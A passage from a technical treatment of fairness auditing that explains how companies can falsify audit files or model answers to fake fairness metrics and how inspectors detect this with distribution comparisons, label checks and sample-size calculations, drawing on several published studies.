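Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data and tested every model on people whose records they had left unchanged. On census data, resampling near the cut-off reduced the gap in one model's predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. These figures measure how the new model treats real people. A company that gave an auditor its resampled training file as a record of past decisions would be using the method for a quite different purpose.

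Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, in *FairWASP* (2024), also change only the counts. They argue that in fields such as finance and healthcare, altering a customer's or patient's attributes or labels may be unethical or even illegal. Their method gives the n records weights that sum to n. It chooses the weights that keep the data closest to the original in Wasserstein distance while keeping each group's rate of every outcome within a set tolerance of the overall rate.

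The weights could be fractions, such as 1.37, but Xiong and colleagues prove that whole numbers do just as well, provided there are no ties. They model the change as moving each original record onto some record in the dataset, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. The fairness condition raises or lowers the penalty for each destination. Without ties, each record has one destination with the lowest penalty, which may be itself, and moves there whole. A record's weight is the number of records that end up on it, so 0 means the company deletes the record, 1 means it keeps it and 2 means it duplicates it. Replacing record 4 with a second copy of record 3 therefore gives the four records weights of 1, 1, 2 and 0. Whole numbers are also practical, because the company can feed the resulting file to any training algorithm.

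Feature repair can create new individuals. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep each person's group and outcome but change the features so that they no longer reveal the group. The method works like label transport, but it is applied to each feature instead of the score. In an imaginary example with SAT scores, women average 550 and men 400. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 rank equally high within their own groups, so both receive 625, which nobody could have scored because real SAT scores come in steps of ten.

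A company can also repair the data partially, to preserve more of the information a model needs. One version moves each value part of the way to its target, so halfway repair gives the man 562.5. Another version picks only from values that already occur at the same rank in one of the groups. This avoids impossible numbers, but it can still produce combinations of values that nobody has, because the method repairs each feature separately. Feldman and colleagues assume that the company repairs the data in good faith, to train a fairer model.

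Other methods transport several features at once or generate entirely synthetic people, and these can invent individuals too.

| Method | Invents people | Reverses decisions or labels | Changes counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cut-offs, reject option method, label transport, relaxed constraints | No | Yes, the model's decisions | No |
| Relabelling | No | Yes, past outcomes | No |
| Reweighting, resampling, FairWASP | No | No | Yes |
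| Feature repair, feature transport | Possibly | Only if a model decides again using the new features | No |

### Real people, new records

A file can contain new records even if it has no invented people, because a record includes the decision. After the company reverses the decision in record 4, the file contains a 29-year-old member of B with four years of experience who was selected. The person exists, and other people in B were selected, but no record in the source combines these attributes with a selection.

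If the model always gives the same decision to people with the same features and group, each combination of features and group occurs in the source with only one decision. Reversing a decision then always creates a record outside the source's support, which is the set of records that occur in it. Copying or dropping rows never creates such a record.

An inspector has to compare features, groups and decisions together to find the new record. In that comparison, the KL divergence from the source becomes infinite. Comparing only features and groups won't reveal the record, because those haven't changed, and comparing only groups and decisions won't either, because record 3 is already a selected member of B.

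Missing columns can hide a reversal. The woman whom Kamiran and Calders relabel is native-born, has a high school diploma and applied for a job in education. Nobody in their table with all three attributes was hired, but another native-born woman with a high school diploma was hired for a board position. If the file left out the type of job, the two women's records would be identical after the relabelling. The inspector therefore needs every feature that the model uses. Randomised decisions cause a similar problem, because two identical applicants can get different results, so a reversed decision may match an existing record.

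A record that is missing from the source is evidence of tampering only if the company was supposed to draw the file from that source, as in the audits that Lafargue and colleagues describe. A file of next year's applicants will contain new combinations of age, experience and education even if the company is honest.

### Which files an inspector needs

An inspector can find impossible values using only the audit file and a description of what each column may contain. For example, an entry of 5.002 in a column of whole years is suspicious. But this check catches only careless changes. The inspector needs the source data to discover that nobody aged 29 has eight years of experience. Finding out who the altered record originally described requires an applicant number that links it to the application form.

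Full feature repair leaves another sign in the audit file, because it gives each repaired feature nearly the same distribution in both groups. If men and women in the file have almost identical distributions of age, experience and previous salary, the inspector has good reason to ask for the source data, although the similarity doesn't prove that anyone altered the file.

To detect reversed decisions, the inspector needs the decision log, which records what the live system decided about each applicant. The log lists record 4 as rejected, but the audit file lists it as selected.

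If the company kept no log, the inspector can run the live model on the same applicants. This has to be the version that was in use when the company made the decisions, with the same cut-offs, because a model retrained since then may give different answers even if the company did not tamper with the predictions. If the model randomises, only the log can show what decision a particular person received. If an auditor sends queries about imaginary applicants, the log contains no decisions about them, so the inspector has to test the live model.

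To detect changed counts, the inspector needs a complete list of applicants with a unique number for each. A number that appears twice in the audit file indicates a copied row. If the company has removed or reassigned the numbers, a row and its copy may look like two similar people. Some repetition is normal, especially when a file has few columns. Kamiran and Calders' ten applicants include two pairs who are identical in every column, even before any resampling. Two applicants with the same date of birth, postcode and salary to the cent would be much more suspicious.

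Deleted rows leave nothing in the audit file to inspect. If the file is supposed to cover everyone, the inspector can compare the number of rows with the number of people on the company's list of applicants. If a company with 1,000 applicants dropped 100 rejected members of B, the file would have only 900 rows. But if the company was asked for a sample of 100, most applicants are missing for a legitimate reason. Even if every row is genuine and matches the log, the inspector still has to find out whether the company left out rejected members of B more often than chance would explain.

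## Why comparing distributions shows what the fairness metric hides

If an inspector can match every row of the audit file to the company's decision log, reversed decisions are easy to find. But the rows may have no applicant numbers, or the inspector may have only a sample. The inspector can instead compare the whole audit set with a reference distribution, a trusted distribution of records that includes the decisions users really received. This can reveal changes that the fairness metric misses, because the metric is calculated from very little of the information in the file.

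### What the metric discards

The company has about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to choose which 40 of the 280 rejected members of group B to mark as selected. Every choice gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.80, because the ratio depends only on the two groups' selection rates.

Biases can also cancel out within a group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that its overall rate looks fair. Suppose half of B's 400 members have a degree. If the company selects 120 of the 200 graduates and 40 of the 200 others, B's rate is 0.40, the same as if it had selected 80 from each subgroup.

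Two very different files can have the same ratio. But the ratio depends only on the distribution of group and decision, so the company must change that distribution to raise the ratio from 0.60 to 0.80, and we can calculate the smallest change needed.

### The least a company has to change

Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all records, which post-processing leaves fixed. Suppose the company changes A's selection rate by δ_A and B's by δ_B. To reduce the demographic parity gap by d, the two changes must add up to at least d in size. Changing A's rate by δ_A means giving a different decision in a share π_A · |δ_A| of all records, and likewise for B. The total share is therefore

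π_A · |δ_A| + π_B · |δ_B| ≥ min(π_A, π_B) · d

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the original and altered distributions of group and decision. An inspector can calculate it by adding the absolute changes in the shares of the four group-decision combinations and halving the sum. In the example, the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the smaller group makes up 40% of the file, so at least 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of the records must change. The 40 reversals in B meet this minimum exactly.

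In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot and colleagues reach the same limit by counting answers. Reversing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. To bring a gap g down to a tolerance ε, the company therefore needs at least

m = (g − ε) · n_min

reversals, rounded up. Here that is (0.20 − 0.10) × 400 = 40, which is again 4% of the 1,000 records. The distributional version also covers a company that copies selected members of B and drops an equal number of rejected ones, since this leaves the group shares fixed.

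Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers a company must reverse to hide half of its gap, and it can be very small. For a model trained on the criminal justice dataset COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap is 0.164 and the audit set contains 1,389 people, 473 of them in the smaller group. Hiding half the gap takes 39 reversals, or 2.8% of the answers. For a model that classifies Twitter posts as hateful or not, the gap between languages is only 0.008, and the smaller group has 1,519 of the 18,225 posts. Hiding half of it takes seven reversals, or 0.04% of the answers.

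### What each comparison reveals

How much of this change an inspector can find depends on which columns they compare. One way to measure the difference is the KL divergence of the audit set P from the reference Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) · ln[P(z) / Q(z)]

The sum runs over the records z that occur in the audit set. After the company reverses 40 decisions in B, the results are:

| Columns compared | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
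|---|---|---|
| Features and group | 0 | 0 |
| Group and decision | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| Features, group and decision | 0.04 | infinite |

The first row is zero because the company hasn't touched those columns. In the second row, only B's two shares differ. Selected members of B rise from 0.12 to 0.16 of all records and rejected members fall from 0.28 to 0.24, so the divergence is

0.16 · ln(0.16 / 0.12) + 0.24 · ln(0.24 / 0.28) ≈ 0.009

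It is finite because the reference contains all four combinations of group and decision.

The third row assumes that the reference contains only one decision for each combination of features and group. A reversed record therefore lies outside the reference's support, and just one among the 1,000 records makes the formula divide by zero.

Lafargue and colleagues found the same contrast on census data after raising the disparate impact ratio from 0.30 to 0.80. One of their attacks, which edits only the group and decision columns, produced a divergence of 0.03 on those two columns and an infinite divergence once the features were included. Another attack, which replaces some records with copies of other real records, produced a divergence of 0.03 in both comparisons.

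The order of the two distributions matters. If the reference comes first, the divergence is infinite for any honest sample of 100 applicants, because the other 900 are missing from the sample. If the audit set comes first, the divergence is finite for honest samples but can't reveal cherry-picking when every record is unique. Each of the 100 records then makes up 1/100 of the sample and 1/1,000 of the reference, so the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, whichever 100 people the company picked. To detect cherry-picking, the inspector has to compare something coarser, such as group and decision.

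### When the divergence stops being infinite

Inspectors often group values into bins, such as age bands instead of exact ages, which can hide a reversal. In the earlier example, a rejected 29-year-old member of B had four years of experience and a selected 38-year-old member of B had twelve. If the inspector records only "under 40" and "under 15 years", the two have the same features, so marking the younger applicant as selected produces a record that already exists in the reference.

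Missing columns and randomised decisions have the same effect, because the reference may then contain both decisions for people with the same features. A company that knows which columns the inspector has can choose to reverse decisions for these people.

Some inspectors also avoid the infinity by smoothing, which adds a tiny probability to every possible record so that the formula never divides by zero. If they give each missing record a probability of one in a million, each reversal among the 1,000 applicants adds 0.001 · ln(1,000), or about 0.007, and 40 reversals add 0.28. With one in a billion, the same 40 reversals add 0.55. Because the total depends on the smoothing, the inspector can interpret it only by comparing it with the values that honest samples give under the same smoothing.

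Merging records into bins can hide some of the difference between the distributions, because it can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. But as long as the inspector keeps group and decision as separate columns, the divergence can't fall below 0.009, the value those two columns give on their own.

Inspectors have a good reason to accept this loss of sensitivity. Correcting a typing error or rounding a salary to the nearest dollar can also create a record that the reference lacks, and the divergence is infinite whether there is one such record or 500. A count of the unmatched records, with a list of how each differs from its nearest match, is more useful than an infinite divergence.

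### Four ways to measure the difference

Lafargue and colleagues use the KL divergence and three other measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions:

KS = maxₓ |F_audit(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of people with a value of x or less. For yes-or-no decisions, the KS statistic is the difference in selection rates, which is 0.10 within B, 0 within A and 0.04 for everyone together. The inspector should test each group separately, because changes in the two groups can cancel out in the total. If the company reverses 27 decisions in each group and keeps the total at 420 offers, the ratio still passes 0.80, but the KS statistic for everyone together is zero.

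The test is also useful for scores. Lowering a cut-off doesn't change the scores, but under the plain-distance version of label transport, B takes on A's score distribution. The share of B scoring below 0.50 then falls from 70% to 50%, so the KS statistic within B is at least 0.20.

The Wasserstein distance, which label transport applies to scores, can also compare whole records. If a reversed decision counts as a distance of 1, the 40 reversals give 40 / 1,000 = 0.04. Including the features doesn't change this, because no other way of matching the records gives a smaller total distance than undoing the reversals. The distance is therefore the same whether the 40 people had scored 0.49 or 0.05.

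Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two records are. Changing someone's age from 29 to 29.001 can make the KL divergence infinite but adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance. But the inspector has to choose the units carefully. If the file lists salaries in dollars, a one-dollar difference counts as much as a reversed decision, and ordinary variation in pay between honest samples will hide 40 reversed decisions.

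The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) defines it as the distance between two points in an abstract space, each representing one distribution. An inspector can calculate it from three averages:

MMD² = mean similarity within the audit set + mean similarity within the reference − 2 · mean similarity between the two

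If two records have a similarity of 1 when they match in group and decision and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared differences in the four shares. That sum is 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032, and the MMD is its square root, about 0.057. When the records also include features, a smoother kernel can assign a similarity between 0 and 1 to records of people with similar age or experience.

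*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) mathematically connects the KS test to the MMD through the Wasserstein distance. When the inspector compares only group and decision, the measures all respond to the same 4% shift, so using several of them adds little. They differ more when the inspector includes the features.

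Comparing features alone can miss a carefully chosen sample. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider a company that sorts its records into four classes by group and decision, then draws the number it needs from each to look fair. If it draws carelessly, someone who knows the usual distribution of ages or postcodes may notice a distortion. Their method picks records that keep the Wasserstein distance from the original data as small as possible. They prove an upper limit on how much better than random guessing a KS test can detect such a sample, and this limit shrinks with the distance. But the company must still change the proportions of the four classes to change the fairness metric, and comparing the joint distribution of group and decision tests for that change directly.

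### How far honest samples stray

Even an honest sample differs from the reference by chance, so the inspector needs to know how large a difference chance can produce. Lafargue and colleagues estimate this by imitating an honest company. The inspector draws many random samples from the reference, each the same size as the audit set, and measures how far each one is from the reference. The inspector then sets the threshold at the distance that 95% of these samples stay below. An audit set beyond the threshold fails the test, as do 5% of honest ones.

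The simulated samples have to be the same size as the submitted one because smaller samples differ more by chance from the distribution they are drawn from. With a fixed threshold of 0.01 for the KL divergence on group and decision, about 57% of honest samples of 100 would fail, while a file of 1,000 records with the 40 reversals would pass, with a divergence of 0.009. The simulated samples should also be drawn using the procedure that the company was supposed to follow. If the auditor asked for exactly 60 people from A and 40 from B, every simulated sample should have those numbers too.

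This method requires the full reference, but an inspector who has only a sample of real decisions can use a permutation test. With 500 audit records and 500 reference records, the inspector randomly splits all 1,000 into two groups of 500 and measures the distance between the groups. Repeating this shows how large a distance chance alone produces. If the two original sets came from the same distribution, the original split was as likely as any other, so the distance between the original sets should rarely be among the largest 5%.

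*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that permutation tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, even if the inspector tries only a random selection of the possible splits. According to *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025), tests based on optimal transport often lack such guarantees for finite samples, but permutation can provide them.

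### How many records the inspector needs

If an honest sample of n records comes from a much larger pool, 2n times its KL divergence on group and decision approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Only three of the four group-and-decision shares can vary freely, because all four must add up to 1. The statistic exceeds 7.81 in about 5% of honest samples.

Suppose the pool has the same proportions as the 1,000 applicants, and the company reverses one in seven of B's rejections before showing a sample to the auditor. If the altered sample has exactly the expected proportions, its divergence is 0.009 at every sample size. The table also shows how often random samples would fail the test:

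| Records in the sample | Divergence needed to fail | 2n × 0.009 | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 1.8 | about 18% |
| 500 | 0.0078 | 9.0 | about 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.0039 | 18.1 | about 96% |

The figures in the third column use the unrounded divergence. To catch the manipulation 80% of the time, the inspector needs about 600 records.

With 100 records, the company could even report perfect parity by marking 20 of B's 40 members as selected instead of 12. The statistic would be 7.0, which still passes. The inspector can make the test stricter by treating the group sizes as fixed, since the auditor set them in advance. Only the two selection rates can then vary, so the test has two degrees of freedom and the threshold falls to 5.99. Perfect parity would now fail, but the ratio of 0.80 would still pass easily.

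Smaller manipulations are much harder to detect, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change. Reversing 20 decisions per 1,000 instead of 40 gives a divergence of 0.0023, so the inspector needs about four times as many records. A company that starts just below the passing mark is therefore much more likely to escape detection than one that starts far below it.

Small groups make this worse. Ferrara recommends that auditors calculate the smallest disparity they could detect in a group of a given size and treat anything smaller as undecided. The same reasoning applies to manipulation. If an audit set of 100 passes this test, the inspector learns little about whether the company reversed four answers.

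These calculations apply to samples. If the audit file covers all 1,000 applicants and the reference lists the same people, random sampling can't account for a difference between 120 and 160 selected members of B. The difference then needs another explanation, and the inspector doesn't need a statistical test to establish that it exists.

### Running several tests at once

Lafargue and colleagues run seven tests on each sample: the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the MMD, each with and without the features, and the KS test on decisions. In their summary of undetected manipulation, they count a sample as manipulated if it fails any one test.

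Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, but together they raise more false alarms. If the seven tests were independent, the chance that an honest sample fails at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

About three in ten honest companies would come under suspicion. The real rate is probably lower, because the tests measure overlapping things and tend to fail on the same samples. But it can still be well above 5%, so an inspector who finds one failure should not report it as if only one test had been run.

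The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and run each at about 0.7%. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even if the tests overlap. But it also raises the threshold for the divergence on group and decision from 7.81 to about 12.1. The sample of 500 with a statistic of 9.0 would then pass, and it would need about 670 records for the statistic to reach the threshold.

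The inspector can often do better by running all seven tests on each simulated honest sample and tightening them together until only 5% of the samples fail any test. If the tests tend to fail the same samples, this tightens them less than dividing the 5% threshold by seven would. The inspector can also choose one main test before seeing the file, most naturally the comparison of group and decision, and use the others to find out what kind of change the company made.

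Looking for records outside the reference doesn't require a 5% threshold. If the company drew its file honestly from the reference and copied it without errors, every record will be in the reference, however small the sample, so an unmatched record can't be due to chance. When the features are complete and the decisions are not random, this lookup can reveal a single reversed answer that none of the tests on group and decision would detect.

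### What the reference has to contain

The comparison works only if the reference contains the decisions users actually received. If the company reverses the same 40 decisions in the reference, the two files match and every distance is zero. Auditors also need a way to obtain the real decisions without trusting the company to supply them, which is a separate problem.

Seeing the real decisions about some people also doesn't guarantee anything about the decisions for the rest. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) study a company that answers an auditor truthfully and then deploys a different model that matches the first only on the people the auditor checked. To widen the gap as much as possible, the company in the example would select all 300 rejected members of A and reject all 120 selected members of B. An auditor who checks 100 people can prevent at most 100 of these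 420 changes, and each remaining change widens the gap by at least 1/600. The gap can therefore grow by at least 320 / 600 = 0.53, whichever 100 people the auditor picks.

This is a worst case, since it assumes the company can deploy a model flexible enough to treat the audited people as exceptions. Verma and colleagues found smaller increases when they restricted the company to ordinary types of model. But the worst case shows why the inspector can't establish how the company treats everyone else from a reference made up only of the audited people, and why the inspector needs decisions from the period the audit is meant to cover.

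Even with a good reference, a difference shows only that the two sets of decisions don't match. Suppose the company recorded its reference in June, deployed a fairer model in July and gave the auditor that model's answers in August. If the new model selects 40% of B instead of 30%, the divergence on group and decision is 0.009, the same as if the company had altered only the auditor's copy. To tell these cases apart, the inspector has to find out what users received in August.

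## What experiments show about detection

An auditor who only sends queries usually can't obtain the decisions that users received. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested a substitute method, checking the company's answers against the truth. Lafargue and colleagues tested comparing the distributions themselves, for a supervisory authority that can demand the company's full data.

### Checking answers against true labels

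In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' design, the auditor collects data on people whose correct labels it already knows, such as whether each person has a job. It sends their features to the company, calculates the demographic parity gap from the company's answers, and counts how many answers disagree with the labels. This count is the detection score, and if it exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company altered its answers. The reasoning is that the company trained its model to be accurate, so changing the answers for another purpose should make them less accurate.

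Suppose the auditor knows which of the 1,000 applicants would do well. The company's real decisions contain 210 mistakes, since it rejects 45 applicants who would do well and selects 165 who would do badly. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.45 in the auditor's copy adds a net 10 mistakes, for a total of 220. The auditor never learns the original total and has to decide whether 220 is suspiciously high.

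Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits on two datasets. The first contains census records from Minnesota in 2018. Two models, a logistic regression and one that combined many small decision trees, used a person's age, sex, race and other attributes to predict whether they had a job. The auditor compared people recorded as only white with everyone else. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. A small image-recognition network predicted attributes such as smiling from each photograph, and the auditor compared men with women.

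The simulated company altered its answers with group-specific thresholds, the reject option method, label transport or relaxed constraints. It could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all the methods could hide the entire original gap. Unaltered predictions differed from the labels for roughly 10% to 20% of people, depending on the dataset and the model, so no single detection threshold would suit every audit.

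In a second experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set the threshold for each task at the error rate of the most accurate model they trained for it. They then measured, in audit sets of 100 to 5,000 people, the largest gap each method could hide without exceeding the threshold. For the smiling task, this hidden gap shrank to zero as the audit set grew. For the other CelebA attribute and both employment models, the company could still hide part of its gap from the largest audits. Relaxed constraints and the reject option method hid the most.

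Relaxed constraints did better here than in Lohaus and colleagues' repair experiments. In these experiments, the answers had to look fair only on the audit set, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues gave each method the settings that had hidden the most bias.

### Why a loose threshold leaves room for hidden bias

Whether someone is smiling is usually obvious from a photograph, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Employment is much harder to predict from age, sex and race, so even honest models make more mistakes and the auditor has to tolerate them. The platform can then pass off altered predictions as ordinary mistakes, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe on a poster about the study as being able to "hide in the noise".

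Suppose the auditor allows mistakes on 25% of the 1,000 applicants, or 250 people, to avoid accusing honest companies. The company's real answers are wrong for 210 people, so its reported answers can contain up to 40 more mistakes. To reach full parity, it reports 80 extra offers to members of B. Each extra offer removes a mistake if the person would do well and adds one otherwise. If 15 of the first 40 people and 8 of the next 40 would do well, the number of mistakes rises by 10 and then by 24, to 244. The company passes with a reported gap of zero, although the real gap is 0.20.

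A larger audit set would not solve this problem. The auditor would measure the disagreement rate more precisely, but a rate of 24.4% would still be below 25%. The hidden gap can therefore level off above zero, however many people the auditor asks about.

If the auditor sets the threshold at the best available model's error rate instead, an honest company with a slightly worse model will fail. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues exclude such false alarms from their theory by assuming that the company's real model always meets the threshold. In practice, an auditor has to balance the risk of accusing honest companies against the risk of missing hidden bias.

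Accuracy is also a weak guide to fairness. When Lafargue and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points, accuracy typically varied by no more than two percentage points either way, but the disparate impact ratio sometimes varied by more than 0.1. Two unmanipulated models can therefore be about equally accurate even if one treats the groups much more equally.

### Why the labels have to stay private

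The label check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what they call the auditor's prior, the set of models the auditor would find believable. Here the prior contains every model that disagrees with the labels less often than the threshold allows.

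The proof relies on the fact that an audit makes sense only if at least one model is both believable and fair. Otherwise, the auditor could conclude that the company was unfair without sending any queries. A company that knows the prior can find a believable, fair model and send the auditor that model's answers.

In the example, a company that had the labels could reverse its rejections of the 25 capable members of B, along with 15 other rejections. This would raise the ratio to 0.80 and reduce the number of disagreements with the labels from 210 to 200, so the altered answers would be more accurate than the real ones.

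The theorem applies to any public source, including a published model or a benchmark dataset. An auditor therefore has to collect its own labels and keep them secret. That is feasible for photographs, which people can label by sight, but much harder for hiring decisions.

### How likely detection is in theory

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also calculate the chance of catching a company that does not know the auditor's labels and changes as few answers as possible. They treat each set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The auditor's labels are one such point, and the believable sets of answers fill a ball around it. The sets of answers that satisfy demographic parity form a plane through the ball. The company moves from its real answers to the nearest point on the plane, and the auditor catches it if that point is outside the ball.

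Let x be the distance from the labels to the plane, divided by the radius of the ball. If the company's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of detection is

1 − (1/Wₙ) · [∫ sinⁿφ dφ + x · (1 − x²)^((n−1)/2)]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(x), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The published formula has a minus sign where this one has a plus. The minus sign is a mistake, because it doesn't follow from the volumes in the proof and can produce probabilities above 1. The lower bound that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive from the formula depends on the same mistake.

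If x = 0, the labels themselves satisfy demographic parity, and the auditor never catches the company because moving its answers to the plane always brings them closer to the labels. If x = 1, the plane only touches the ball, and the auditor always catches the company. With 100 queries, the corrected formula gives a detection probability of about 20% for x = 0.1, 75% for x = 0.2 and 98% for x = 0.3. The check therefore works best when the true outcomes differ strongly between the groups, because fair answers then have to be inaccurate.

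These detection probabilities are probably too high. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume is in the outer 5% of its radius, so treating every point as equally likely means assuming that almost every company's model barely meets the threshold. A company with a more accurate model has more room to alter its answers. If its real answers are 90% of the way from the labels to the edge of the ball, and so use 81% of the permitted disagreements, the company always escapes detection at x = 0.3, where the formula gives an average detection rate of 98%.

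### Comparing a sample with the company's full data

A supervisory authority with the full data needs neither true labels nor a view on how accurate the model should be. In the June 2026 version of their study, Lafargue and colleagues trained a neural network on each of seven datasets and treated its decisions as the company's real ones. They used 5,000 people from Adult, the census dataset on high incomes, and 20,000 from each of the others. They then altered the data in several ways to raise the disparate impact ratio, drew samples of 10% or 20%, and compared the samples with the original data.

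They ran their seven tests on each sample at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the highest ratio that escaped detection:

| Dataset | Groups | Original ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income | Sex | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | Sex | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | Age | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
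| Employment | Disability | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | Disability | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase |
| Bank account fraud | Age | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A ratio counts as undetected if at least one of 100 samples passed all seven tests. The table therefore shows the best result for a company that keeps trying new samples, and a typical altered sample would be easier to detect. Samples chosen with the tests in mind can sometimes pass all of them.

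Changes to people's features were easy to detect at both sample sizes when they raised the ratio to 0.80. Smaller changes sometimes passed, with a ratio of up to 0.49 on Adult. Lafargue and colleagues also tried Fukuchi and colleagues' older sampling method on Adult, and only five of its 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, all five of the smaller size. But Fukuchi and colleagues had designed the method to reach full parity, and it had no setting for a smaller, less conspicuous change.

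The attack closest to post-processing edits only the decision and group columns. Some of its edits move a person to the other group instead of reversing a decision, so it isn't pure post-processing. On the employment, public coverage and bank fraud data, the KL tests rejected every sample from this attack. On the other four datasets, some of its samples passed. The highest undetected ratio on the income data was 0.88 with the smaller sample and 0.83 with the larger one.

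Those passes are surprising, because a reversed decision should normally make the KL divergence infinite. The divergence that Lafargue and colleagues computed was apparently less strict than an exact search for each record.

### Sample size and rare outcomes

The highest undetected ratio was lower with the larger sample on every dataset. On Adult, the largest undetected increase over the original ratio halved, from 0.24 with 500 people to 0.12 with 1,000. On the public coverage data, a small increase went undetected with 2,000 people, but no increase went undetected with 4,000. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that requiring larger samples is the most effective way to limit manipulation.

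Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so doubling a sample should reduce the largest undetectable change by about 29%. When the sample was doubled, the increase in the ratio fell by 31% on the travel and bank fraud data, by 38% or 39% on the mobility and income data, and by only 14% on the employment data.

The exact ratios depend partly on the random draw of samples. When Lafargue and colleagues repeated the search without the two MMD tests, most results moved by 0.03 or less, and the largest change was 0.06. Some ratios fell, even though removing a test can only make it easier for a given sample to pass. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, and the two MMD tests added little to the other five.

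Detection also depends on the original ratio. The income and travel datasets started close to the passing mark of 0.80, so small changes were enough to reach it, and these could go undetected even in samples of 4,000. Adult and the employment data both started at 0.30, and no undetected sample reached 0.80 on either.

In the bank fraud data, a positive prediction flags a person for suspected fraud, so the ratio compares how often the model flags people in each age group. The ratio started at 0.35, yet a sample with perfect parity went undetected because only about 1% of the cases are fraud.

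Suppose the two age groups are the same size, and the model flags 15 people per 1,000 in one and 5 per 1,000 in the other. A sample of 2,000 would then contain about 15 flagged people from the first group and 5 from the second. If the company shows the auditor 10 flagged people from each group, the ratio of flag rates is 1, and the statistic for group and decision is 5.8, below the 7.81 needed to fail. In a sample of 4,000, the expected counts are 30 and 10. Showing 20 from each group would give a statistic of 11.6, which fails. Showing 22 and 18 would give a ratio of about 0.82 and a statistic of 7.6, which just passes.

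This simple calculation gives nearly the same result as the experiment, in which the highest undetected ratio was 1.00 for the smaller sample and 0.80 for the larger. The ratio in this example depends on about 40 of the 4,000 people in the file, so an authority that sets a minimum sample size should count the rarer decisions as well as the rows.

Lafargue and colleagues found an even stronger effect of sample size in experiments with images. They trained three networks to predict whether celebrities in CelebA were attractive, and compared people with and without heavy makeup. The original ratio was about 0.35. Pixel distances are a poor measure of whether two photographs look alike, so the tests used numerical summaries of the images, which other image-recognition networks can produce. With 10% samples, the highest undetected ratio was at least 0.70 for every combination of networks, and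 usually at least 0.95. With 20% samples, the highest undetected ratio was below 0.70 for every combination.

Verma and colleagues found, in tests with logistic regression and neural networks, that auditing more people also reduced the bias a company could add after an honest audit. Choosing people near the cut-off worked better than choosing them at random, but neither this nor a larger audit set eliminated the added bias.

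### Truth and real decisions as evidence

The two designs differ most for people near the cut-off, whose decisions post-processing is most likely to change. Reversing 40 rejections creates 40 differences from the company's full data but adds only 10 disagreements with the truth.

Even if the auditor knew that the company's honest error rate was exactly 21%, it would need about 10,400 labelled people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. An auditor that compares groups and decisions with a trusted reference needs only about 600 people for the same chance of detection.

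One advantage of the label check is that the company supplies only the answers. If the company also falsifies its full data, the authority's comparison of the file with that data fails completely, but private labels may still expose answers that are too inaccurate. However, an honest company with a poor model can fail the label check, even though its file would match its full data.

An auditor can also use real decisions without having the full data. Suppose it has already learned, through the company's public service, how the model treats k of the people in the audit set. If the company reverses m of its n answers, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the chance of finding at least one reversal among these people as

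1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the company can't recognise a person whose real decision the auditor knows. With 40 reversals among 1,000 answers and 50 known decisions, the chance is 87% if the company recognises none of them and 64% if q is one half. The paper also suggests using labels from crowdworkers, but these would work only on very easy tasks. An honest model with an error rate of 21% would disagree with about 10 of 50 correct labels.

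Access to a model's internals can help more than extra queries in detecting a different kind of manipulation, in which a company answers a query with the model's response to some other input. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors of this manipulation on 1,500 small classifiers, with between 1 and 1,400 queries per model. The detectors' access ranged from the final prediction alone to all the hidden layers (a network's intermediate calculations). Access improved detection more than extra queries or a larger detector did, and the layers nearest the input helped most. Extra queries and larger detectors mattered more than access for estimating a model's demographic parity gap.

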